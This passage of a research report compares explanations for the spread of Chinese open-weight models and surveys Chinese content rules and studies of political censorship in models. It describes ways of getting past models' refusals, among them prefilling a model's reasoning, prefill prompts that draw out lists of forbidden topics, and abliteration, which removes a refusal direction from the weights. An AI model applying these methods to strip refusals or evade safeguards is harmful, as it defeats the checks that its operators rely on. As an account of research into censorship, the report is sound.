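It is unclear how many American companies have switched to Chinese models. According to ChinaFile, a widely repeated figure of 80% comes from a venture capitalist's remark about start-ups that approach his firm. A survey by Menlo Ventures, another investor, found that Chinese models account for only about 10% of large American companies' use of open models. Data from the payments company Ramp, reported in Fortune (2026), shows that 6.1% of businesses that paid for AI in July 2026 were paying for a platform that serves open models, including American ones, up from 4.5% in January. OpenRouter's much higher figures come from customers who chose a service that makes it easy to switch models.

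### Fear of liability and closed weights

The strongest remaining argument that law explains the shift is that it may discourage American companies from releasing their models' weights. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the output and fix problems when someone complains. Once it publishes the weights, rightholders can search them for memorised text without filters for as long as they like, and the company can't recall the copies. A cautious lawyer might accept training on disputed books but advise against releasing the model.

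This would explain how American companies could lead in closed models while Chinese companies published more large open ones. It doesn't require Chinese training data to be better, so it is consistent with venture investor James Wang's claim in ChinaFile that "the data everyone uses is largely the same".

American companies kept weights private before the lawsuits began. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights in 2020, two years before anyone sued it over training data. When it withheld details of GPT-4's data and design in March 2023, it cited competition and safety. Mark Zuckerberg also cited safety in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. These statements are weak evidence, because companies are unlikely to admit that they fear copyright suits. The timing of OpenAI's decision on GPT-3 is stronger evidence.

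Lawsuits also did not stop companies from publishing weights. Meta, Google and Nvidia did so while authors' suits against them were pending. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025 during its dispute with the New York Times.

A commercial motive explains the pattern more simply than legal differences do. A company that earns money by selling access to its best model would lose some of that income by giving the weights away. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, although Chinese copyright owners pose little financial threat to it. Chinese start-ups had fewer foreign customers to lose and more to gain from becoming known.

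Fear of liability probably had more effect on disclosure, as Meta's silence about its book collections after 2023 suggests. But the lack of disclosure can't have driven many users away from American models, because developers adopted Qwen in very large numbers without knowing what was in its training data either.

Judge Stein's decision in the OpenAI cases could provide a better test. If fear of lawsuits has kept weights private, a clear win for OpenAI should lead the American companies being sued to publish larger models over the following year, while companies that nobody has sued should change less. Internal messages that emerge in the lawsuits could also show whether lawyers blocked a release.

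### The explanations compared

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers can train on more text | Weak enforcement; DeepSeek's open use of pirated books | American companies used similar books; Japan has no rival to Qwen; Llama led while authors were suing Meta | Weak for the shift so far |
| Fear of lawsuits keeps American weights private | Published weights are easier to search and impossible to recall; few very large American releases | OpenAI closed its models before the suits; several defendants still published weights | Possible, but probably minor |
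| Model quality | Chinese models took the lead on Arena about seven months before they led in downloads | Fits large models better than the small ones that dominate downloads | Strong |
| Range of sizes | Qwen is in the top ten of every size class | Cannot explain the success of DeepSeek or Kimi | Strong for Qwen |
| Meta's retreat | No small Llama 4 models; later turn to closed models | Explains Llama's losses better than Qwen's gains | Strong |
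| Licence terms | Apache and MIT are simpler than Llama's licence | Mistral declined under Apache; Qwen2.5-3B spread under a non-commercial licence | Moderate, mainly for companies |
| Price | Adopters' most common reason; 60% to 90% cheaper than leading closed models | American open models are cheap too | Strong for open over closed, weak for Chinese over American |
| Chinese state support | Public investment, computing centres and data | Qwen's Chinese rivals could benefit too; Baidu stayed closed for years | Moderate for the number of Chinese labs |
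| Demand within China | Chinese-linked papers supply a large part of the growth in research use | Does not explain adoption in South Korea or the US | Strong for global totals, weak for adoption abroad |
| US export controls | Scarce chips reward efficient, open models; forks rose around policy events | The study guesses country from time of day and overlaps with DeepSeek V3's release | Plausible, but poorly tested |

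## Chinese content rules and how they shape the training of models

China regulates the content of training text as well as its ownership. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China has to screen its training data for political content, train the model to refuse some questions and answer others, and file the service with the internet regulator. Some of these rules affect the model's weights, and therefore any downloaded copy, while others apply only to the public chatbot.

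The rules don't clearly bind a lab that only publishes weights abroad. But the best-known Chinese labs also serve the Chinese public, and making a separate model for foreigners would cost extra.

### The Interim Measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models "that have lawful sources", not to infringe intellectual property, and to get people's consent to use their personal information unless another law allows the use. The Measures contain no exception for text and data mining, so they don't settle whether China's copyright statute permits it.

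Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony. The article also forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". These categories are vague enough that an accurate account of a famine could count as harming the nation's image.

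Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to delete it and to correct the problem with measures such as further training, so a complaint about one answer can lead to a change in the model's weights. Under Article 19, inspectors can ask where the training data came from. Chinese officials can therefore demand information about Kimi's data that Moonshot has not given the foreign companies that build on the model.

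### Screening the training data

The Measures set no numerical limits. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, added them in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, which is compulsory for many services.

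Under both standards, a provider must sample each data source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must reject the whole source. That term covers 29 types of content, including incitement to subversion, pornography, age discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement.

Suppose a developer wants to use an online forum and checks 1,000 random posts. If the checkers flag 62, the rate is 6.2%, and the developer must leave out the entire forum, including the 94% of posts that nobody flagged. If they flag 43, the rate is 4.3%, and the developer may collect it. The margin of error for the second result is:

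1.96 × √(0.043 × 0.957 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 3.0% to 5.6%. Neither standard sets a minimum sample for this check, and a small sample makes mistakes more likely. A forum with a true rate of 7% would still pass about 29% of the time if only 100 posts were sampled.

The developer must then filter all the collected text, using methods such as keywords, classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) and human spot checks. Assessors read at least 4,000 random items from the full training set, of which 96% must be clean, and run automated checks on at least 10% of the set, of which 98% must be clean. A training set with the forum's flagged rate of 4.3% would fail both tests without filtering. The developer would have to remove just over half of the flagged posts to reach 98%.

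The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. Each of the eight types of content that violate socialist values must have at least 200 entries. Keyword filtering is crude because a page that argues for Taiwan's independence uses many of the same words as one that argues against it.

A compliant model may still have learned a lot about forbidden subjects. Two percent of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens is 720 billion, more than the whole Common Pile after cleaning. The 2% limit applies to all 29 types of content together, so a developer could meet it mainly by removing pornography. But a keyword filter could remove nearly everything about one narrow subject and barely change the total.

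TC260-003 also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, a ban that probably covered many foreign news sites. The 2025 standard dropped that clause. It still tells developers to combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", without giving a ratio.

### Copyright inside the content standards

Copyright infringement is one of the 29 types, so a shadow library should easily fail the 5% test. Yet DeepSeek named Anna's Archive as a source in March 2024, just after TC260 published its document. This suggests that DeepSeek wasn't very worried about the rule, but it doesn't prove a violation, because DeepSeek must have collected the books earlier and the standards cover public services, not research models.

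Both standards forbid developers from collecting pages that a website closes to crawlers through robots.txt. This gives Chinese website owners an opt-out that the copyright statute lacks. Under the 2025 standard, assessors check 100 items from the data a developer collected itself, and none may come from a source that had refused collection. If a developer ignored robots.txt and 8% of its items came from closed sites, as in Fan and colleagues' English collection, the chance that a random sample of 100 would include none of those items is only about 1 in 4,000.

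On paper, then, Chinese developers lack the free access to data that OpenAI warned about.

The draft of a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), requires developers to record the source of every item. If they fine-tune on another model's output, they must also record which version of that model produced it and when. If the final standard kept this rule and Moonshot followed it, the company should have records that could help settle whether it trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers.

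### Questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer

The standards also require testing of the finished model. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions that might provoke a harmful or unreliable answer, and assessors draw at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of 31 risks, which are the 29 types plus inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive services such as medical advice.

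For the refusal test, the provider writes two more sets of at least 500 questions each, and assessors draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

A developer therefore can't pass by training a model to refuse every question about China. The model has to answer many of them without harming the national image, which gives the developer a reason to teach it officially acceptable answers. The rules can lead to slanted answers as well as refusals.

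The 90% test alone gives providers little reason to change a model's political answers. The standards require at least 50 questions each on subversion, national security and image, and separatism. If a provider includes only that minimum in a set of 2,000, about 75 of the 1,000 sampled questions will be on these subjects. A model could fail all of them and still score about 92.5%.

The refusal test is harder to pass that way. At least 60 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse must cover the same three subjects, so about 36 of the 300 questions that assessors draw would cover them. The model may answer at most 15 of the 300.

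Both standards apply the 90% test to a model's output before any other processing, so a provider can't pass by filtering out the model's forbidden answers, though it might be able to pass by adding hidden instructions to each prompt. The 2025 standard also requires test questions in every language the service supports. If a Chinese chatbot supports English, its developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers in English, and foreign developers who download the same weights will get those answers too.

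### Which rules reach the weights

| Rule | What it changes | Does the effect come with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% limit for each source; filtering of all training data | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Yes, as gaps or a different balance of text |
| 90% test of answers; refusal tests | Mainly post-training | Yes, if the developer publishes the version it tested |
| Retraining after illegal output | Post-training | Only in versions published after the retraining |
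| Screening users' questions; suspending repeat offenders; human monitors | The public service | No |
| Keyword checks for models on phones and other devices | Software installed alongside the model | No, unless the developer includes that software |

The service rules can make a Chinese chatbot look more censored than the model behind it. Under TC260-003, a provider had to take measures such as suspending a user who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider set the number of violations. A company that runs the weights on its own servers has no such controls unless it builds them.

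For models that run on a phone, the 2025 standard requires a separate security module that checks the model's output against a keyword list and updates the list whenever the phone is online. The drafters evidently did not expect training alone to keep such a model within the rules.

A foreign developer who starts from a version of a model that has only been pretrained gets the effects of data filtering but avoids most of the later training to refuse questions and give approved answers.

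### Filing with the regulator

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under TC260's 2024 document, the provider may assess itself or hire someone else to do it. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report. A provider that fails a requirement can explain why and submit a plan to meet it later, so the pass rates are not absolute.

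The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) distinguishes filing from a separate registration process. Apps that directly use a filed model register with the regulator's local branch and should display the model's name and filing number. Cursor could not have left Kimi out of its launch material for Composer 2 so easily if it had launched the product in China.

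These rules give Chinese companies a legal reason to choose Chinese base models. TC260-003 required any provider using someone else's base model to choose one that its developer had filed, which would normally exclude Meta's Llama. The 2025 standard does not repeat that requirement, but apps that use a filed model can still use the registration route. Content law may have contributed to the strong demand for Chinese models within China, though no study appears to have measured the effect. It can't explain why developers outside China chose Qwen.

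Foreign companies also file. Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### Publishing weights only abroad

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese lab that put weights on Hugging Face and offered no chatbot or paid access in China would therefore seem to be outside the Measures. Publishing weights also may not count as a service, because weights generate nothing until someone runs them.

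The Measures do not mention open-weight models. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes the regulation of such models as still developing. It notes that the Hangzhou court in the Ultraman case held a platform responsible partly because it had adapted an open model and earned money from the results. Under that reasoning, a company that runs a service faces more legal risk than one that only releases weights.

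Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all run chatbots in China. They could legally publish a different model abroad, but they would have to train and test it separately. Separate post-training would be fairly cheap, but a second pretraining run would cost nearly as much as the first. If a lab does make a separate version for foreign users, that version is therefore more likely to keep the filtered pretraining than the Chinese post-training.

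### How strictly China applies the rules

The number of filings has grown quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 by 31 October 2026, an increase of 497 in ten months, along with 955 registered apps. The process evidently doesn't stop companies from launching products, but the totals can't show how demanding it is without a count of rejections.

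Officials act against products already on the market. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign they took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The campaign covered misuse of AI applications in general, so these numbers don't measure how closely officials police political answers. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) also reports special enforcement actions by the regulator's Shanghai branch.

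The data rules are harder to enforce than the rules on answers. An official can type a question into a chatbot in seconds, but checking 10% of Qwen3's training data would mean processing 3.6 trillion tokens. In their introduction to the 2025 standard, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce its stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely. A lab that wants to avoid trouble has more reason to train the model's answers carefully than to remove every forbidden page. The next section covers direct tests of the models, which are better evidence of what the labs did than the rules are.

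### Changes in 2026

China has added new rules but kept the Interim Measures, which the regulator still cited in November 2026 as the basis for filing. An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January (Merits & Tree), and rules for AI companions followed on 15 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on draft interim measures*). The companion rules impose content requirements and safety assessments on services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The draft of these rules did not cover products for users overseas (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*).

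A broader change is still a proposal. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China published a revised draft of its general rules for internet services (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*, 2026). The draft adds a section on AI services that would forbid using algorithms to disrupt public opinion online or evade supervision, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026).

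Article 30 of the draft could matter more for open weights. It would forbid anyone to supply data, technology or software to people they know are producing banned content. A lab that publishes weights rarely knows what a particular user will do with them, so the article would probably not stop ordinary releases. But it has no exception for open-source software, so a cautious lab might release less.

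### Content rules in the United States

The US government also tries to influence what models say about politics, mainly through what it buys. An executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order was aimed particularly at developers who build ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion into a model's answers. Neutrality is also a vague standard, so a company that wants government contracts might change its post-training as a precaution.

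But the order applies only to models that agencies buy. It sets no limit on political content in training data and doesn't require a company to file a model before offering it to the public. A developer can sell the government one version and publish the weights of another, or not sell to the government at all.

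## Political answers and values in models built on Chinese and American bases

Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics much more often than American models do, and when they answer, they often give false information or repeat the government's account. A developer who builds on a Chinese model can easily remove most of the refusals, but the official framing is harder to remove. Some derivatives show almost none of the original's censorship, while one Japanese derivative refused or hedged on more than a third of test questions. American models also have political slants, some of which seem to come from Chinese state media in their training text.

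### Refusals and false answers about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. They took the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

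When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely wrong answers 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

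The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions. This fits the explanation that companies were complying with China's content rules, because weaker technology or different customers should make Chinese models do badly on every subject. ChatGLM's low refusal rate also fits, since its developers released it before the rules took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low rate, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the censorship.

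A model can also favour China without refusing to answer. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that Qwen listed guidelines telling it to "focus on China's achievements" but stay neutral about other countries. Models sometimes invent such guidelines, so the list is weaker evidence than the model's answers.

### Censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's official app adds filters that can interrupt or overwrite an answer. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested the downloadable weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to find out what censorship remains without those filters.

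They listed 96 sensitive subjects, drawn largely from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They then gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, discarded any that American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 skipped its usual reasoning on these questions, giving a stock answer praising China in 97% of cases and refusing outright in the rest.

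The team had picked those prompts because R1 censored its answers to them, so the prompts can't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, the team asked 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored all 30 answers on 66 subjects and more than 90% of answers on another 20.

R1's censorship depended heavily on the form of the request. The model summarised and translated texts on the same subjects with no sign of censorship. It also answered 98% of the censored prompts when the team started its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them where necessary. A company that uses R1 to summarise news might therefore never notice the censorship, and a hosting company whose software makes the model reason first could remove most of it by accident.

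That might explain a puzzling result in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, R1's answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on US politics.

Other Chinese models censored fewer of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, though its official web version was much stricter. Counting clear refusals misses false answers, which are common in other Qwen models.

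### Telling censorship from ignorance

A model may give a false account of the Tiananmen protests because its developer trained it not to give the true one, or because it never learned the true one. Anyone building on the model may be able to bring out facts it has already learned by retraining it, but they have to supply facts that were missing from its data from another source.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested two Qwen3 models by asking them the same question repeatedly. If a model usually denies something but occasionally describes it correctly and in detail, it must have learned the facts. The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and chose 90 that Qwen3-32B tended to get wrong. They checked its answers against more than 1,500 facts extracted from an American model's answers and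 verified with another. Qwen3 often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones.

Three methods increased true answers the most: dropping the chat format and letting the model continue a piece of text, showing it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. The fine-tuning examples didn't cover the sensitive subjects, so any facts the model gave about those subjects must have come from earlier training. No method removed all the false answers.

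This test can show that a model has learned a fact, but it can't easily show that a model hasn't. If a model mentions a fact in one answer out of 20, the chance that ten answers all omit it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The test is least informative for questions that a model always refuses, and Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that sometimes get a true answer. Some of their prompts also contained part of the answer. One had the model continue a text that already stated that Chinese policies had affected Uyghur traditions, and a model could write a plausible continuation without having learned much about the subject.

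Refusal counts can lead to the opposite mistake, treating ignorance as censorship. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know". *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which covers questions about political figures, notes that some apparent refusals came from models that didn't recognise the person.

Instead of relying on a model's answers, researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to true and false statements. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) does this with 31 facts. One model strongly favoured the true statement that China sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989. It favoured a false statement just as strongly when the true one was that China censors discussion of the massacre today. The paper labels the first true statement neutral and the second provocative, but they also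 state different facts, so the model may have learned about 1989 and not about the censorship that followed.

A model's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence. In one example from Naseh and colleagues, QwQ-32B's reasoning covered the mourning for the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, the declaration of martial law and the crackdown of 3–4 June. The model then answered that it couldn't summarise the events, even though its reasoning contained the information needed to do so.

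*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the same pattern on a larger scale. On nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics, R1's reasoning contained more keywords from the question than its answer did. But reasoning usually starts by restating the question, so it would probably contain more of those keywords on harmless topics too. Comparing the two sets of topics would show how much of the difference is due to censorship.

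Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more honest. R1's censorship largely ended when Naseh and colleagues forced the model to start reasoning, but Casademunt and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made little difference to Qwen3's honesty.

### The language and script of the question

All the models Pan and Xu tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. A Chinese model's censorship therefore affects people who use it in English too.

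Refusal counts may understate the effect of language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that four Chinese models often avoided political requests in Chinese without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels. Such evasions made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

A model's answer to a political question can change even with the script it is written in. Taiwan uses Traditional characters and mainland China uses Simplified ones, and software can convert a sentence from one to the other without changing its wording. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) used such conversions to test NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model. Given the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC", the model assigned "yes" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Similar statements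 about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed almost no difference.

The slant probably comes from the training text. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. NVIDIA also used data generated by Chinese models in post-training, so some of the slant could have come from that data. When Ko changed "Taiwan" to "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probability of "yes" in Simplified characters fell from 0.91 to 0.23. This suggests the model's answer depended on associations between words rather than a consistent position on Taiwan's status.

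### American and European models

Researchers had found political differences between models from several countries before most of these tests. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The models' moral judgements varied with their region of origin and the language of the prompt. American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Buyl and colleagues concluded that models appear to reflect their creators' worldview, but comparing finished models can't separate a developer's deliberate choices from the effects of the training text.

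In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training text directly by further training Meta's Llama 2 13B on news scripted by the Chinese state. The model's original training data had included little or no Chinese state media. Osmonbekov (2026) reports the results in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. After only 6,400 examples, the retrained model's answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original's in nearly 80% of comparisons, against about 50% if the training had no effect. After 64,000 examples, its answers described China as democratic, while the original's had called it an autocracy.

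The same researchers asked commercial American models political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o judged the GPT answers, and Claude Opus judged the Claude ones.

The researchers have since repeated the test on newer models with a panel of judges. *Model Audit* explains that a refusal usually loses to a real answer in the comparison. If a model refuses only in English, its Chinese answer therefore tends to count as more favourable to China, whatever it contains. This could affect the results considerably, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 24% of the prompts in at least one language and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%.

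American models also sometimes refuse to criticise foreign governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, most of them American. The models refused 34% of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries that restrict political speech, including China and Thailand, but only 14% of such requests about five freer countries.

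Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same. It is an open-weight model, so developers who build on an American base can inherit this kind of refusal too. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

The refusals may be meant to protect users, since someone who hands out a flyer against the Thai king can go to prison. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. But the researchers sent their requests from Australia, where those laws don't apply.

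European models have been studied less. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, the model from the French company Mistral refused most often in Arabic. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian.

### What R1's derivatives keep

DeepSeek itself made six smaller derivatives of R1 by distilling it into existing Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 examples. On Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 prompts, these models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of answers. Those built on Qwen censored barely more than those built on Llama.

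The rates are probably low because the training examples were mostly about reasoning, mathematics and programming. To test whether distillation can pass on censorship, Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten censored answers, the model censored its responses to 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, the figure rose to 95.5%, and the model's scores in mathematics and science barely fell. The censorship also spread to other topics about China.

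In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) got a very different result for one of DeepSeek's six models, the version built on Llama 70B. They started the model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let it complete the list. They tested each topic with six ordinary requests and counted it as forbidden if the model refused at least half. The model refused topics in every group of China-related subjects they list, including Taiwan, human rights and the Covid-19 pandemic, while the original Llama model refused topics in none of these groups.

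Naseh and colleagues had found censorship in only 0.15% of the same model's answers. The results differ partly because Rager and colleagues searched specifically for topics that the model refuses. The format of the prompts may matter more. In Rager and colleagues' tests, almost every refusal followed an empty reasoning section, which Naseh and colleagues hardly ever saw in the distilled models. The same model could appear censored in one test but not the other if only one team's software made it begin reasoning.

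### Perplexity's R1-1776

The American search company Perplexity tried to remove the censorship from R1 by retraining the model. It identified about 300 censored topics, wrote or collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and released the result as R1-1776. In its own tests, Perplexity found no remaining political censorship and no loss of reasoning ability. Naseh and colleagues also found no censorship in R1-1776's answers to the 10,030 prompts.

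But R1-1776's answers weren't always more accurate than the original R1's. Naseh and colleagues compared the two models on 600 prompts, getting answers from R1 by supplying the start of its reasoning. Two OpenAI models used as judges rated R1 more accurate 58% and 62.5% of the time, respectively. For example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989, while R1 described his career correctly. R1 had evidently learned those facts, so the error probably came from the retraining or from chance.

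Rager and colleagues also found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 refused none of the China-related groups of topics at full precision, but a compressed copy with 8-bit weights refused ten of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service was running a compressed copy, though its developers had tested the full-precision version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

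Compression could undo retraining because it rounds the weights. Suppose the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.01, and retraining has moved a weight from 0.231 to 0.234. Both round to 0.23, so that change disappears. If enough changes disappear, the old behaviour could return. Rager and colleagues did not establish that rounding was the cause, but the case shows why a developer needs to test the exact copy customers will use.

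### National and regional models

Companies that adapt a Chinese model for their own country usually want better performance in the local language, and may not try to remove censorship. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, identified 19 models that six Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four, all based on Qwen, with 300 questions in Simplified Chinese. A Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written the questions to help developers meet China's content rules.

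| Models | Answers that refused or hedged |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% |

Derivative C also described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China and cited the Chinese constitution. All four derivatives had received further pretraining on Japanese text, so this training alone can't explain why only two kept the refusals. Because Ito and Takaguchi don't name the models, others can't check whether C and D started from chat versions of Qwen and the other two from purely pretrained ones.

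Not every refusal in this test is political censorship. One question asks how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a model might refuse to help with any disinformation. Llama 2 13B, an American model, refused 21% of the questions. The test may also overstate what Japanese users would notice, since most of them won't ask questions in Chinese.

In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project, a research group, looked for subtler signs of official influence in models from ten companies, including derivatives. A Swedish government agency paid for the report. None of the companies' models was completely free of what the report calls information guidance, which includes selective or flattering answers as well as refusals. This standard is hard to meet because a single guided answer is enough to fail, and Waight and colleagues' results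 suggest that some American models might fail it too.

Qwen's derivatives also include a Brazilian legal-research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages, according to *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*. A derivative's restrictions don't always come from its base, since developers can add their own. Colville and colleagues mention adaptations of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights.

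### Why refusals are easier to remove than framing

Much of Qwen's political behaviour seems to come from post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 to match the chat version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The match extended to other subjects but failed on sensitive Chinese ones. The same procedure produced no such failure with Llama 2. This supports the expectation that developers can avoid much of the censorship by starting from the pretrained version.

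Developers can remove refusals from a chat version without retraining it, through a method called abliteration. They run the model on harmful and harmless requests and calculate the difference between its average internal activity on each. This gives a direction, r, that is closely linked to refusing. In one form of the method, they then change each matrix W that adds to the model's internal state:

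W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

Here r has length 1 and I is the identity matrix. The new matrix produces the same output as the old one, minus the part that lies along r. In two dimensions, if r is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Without the part along r, the model rarely refuses.

Ko compared two models with their abliterated copies. The original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next refused 23 of the 27 times Ko asked about 1989, and the abliterated copy never refused. The copy was also much better than the original at distinguishing the true statement that the army fired on civilians from its denial. But it still sometimes used official Chinese names for the events, such as "political turmoil".

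Ko used 16 pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan. Each pair's score is the probability of "yes" to the statement on Taiwan's side minus the probability of "yes" to the one on Beijing's side. A score of +1 means full agreement with Taiwan's position, and −1 means full agreement with Beijing's.

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
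| NVIDIA Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, abliterated, with added instructions | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

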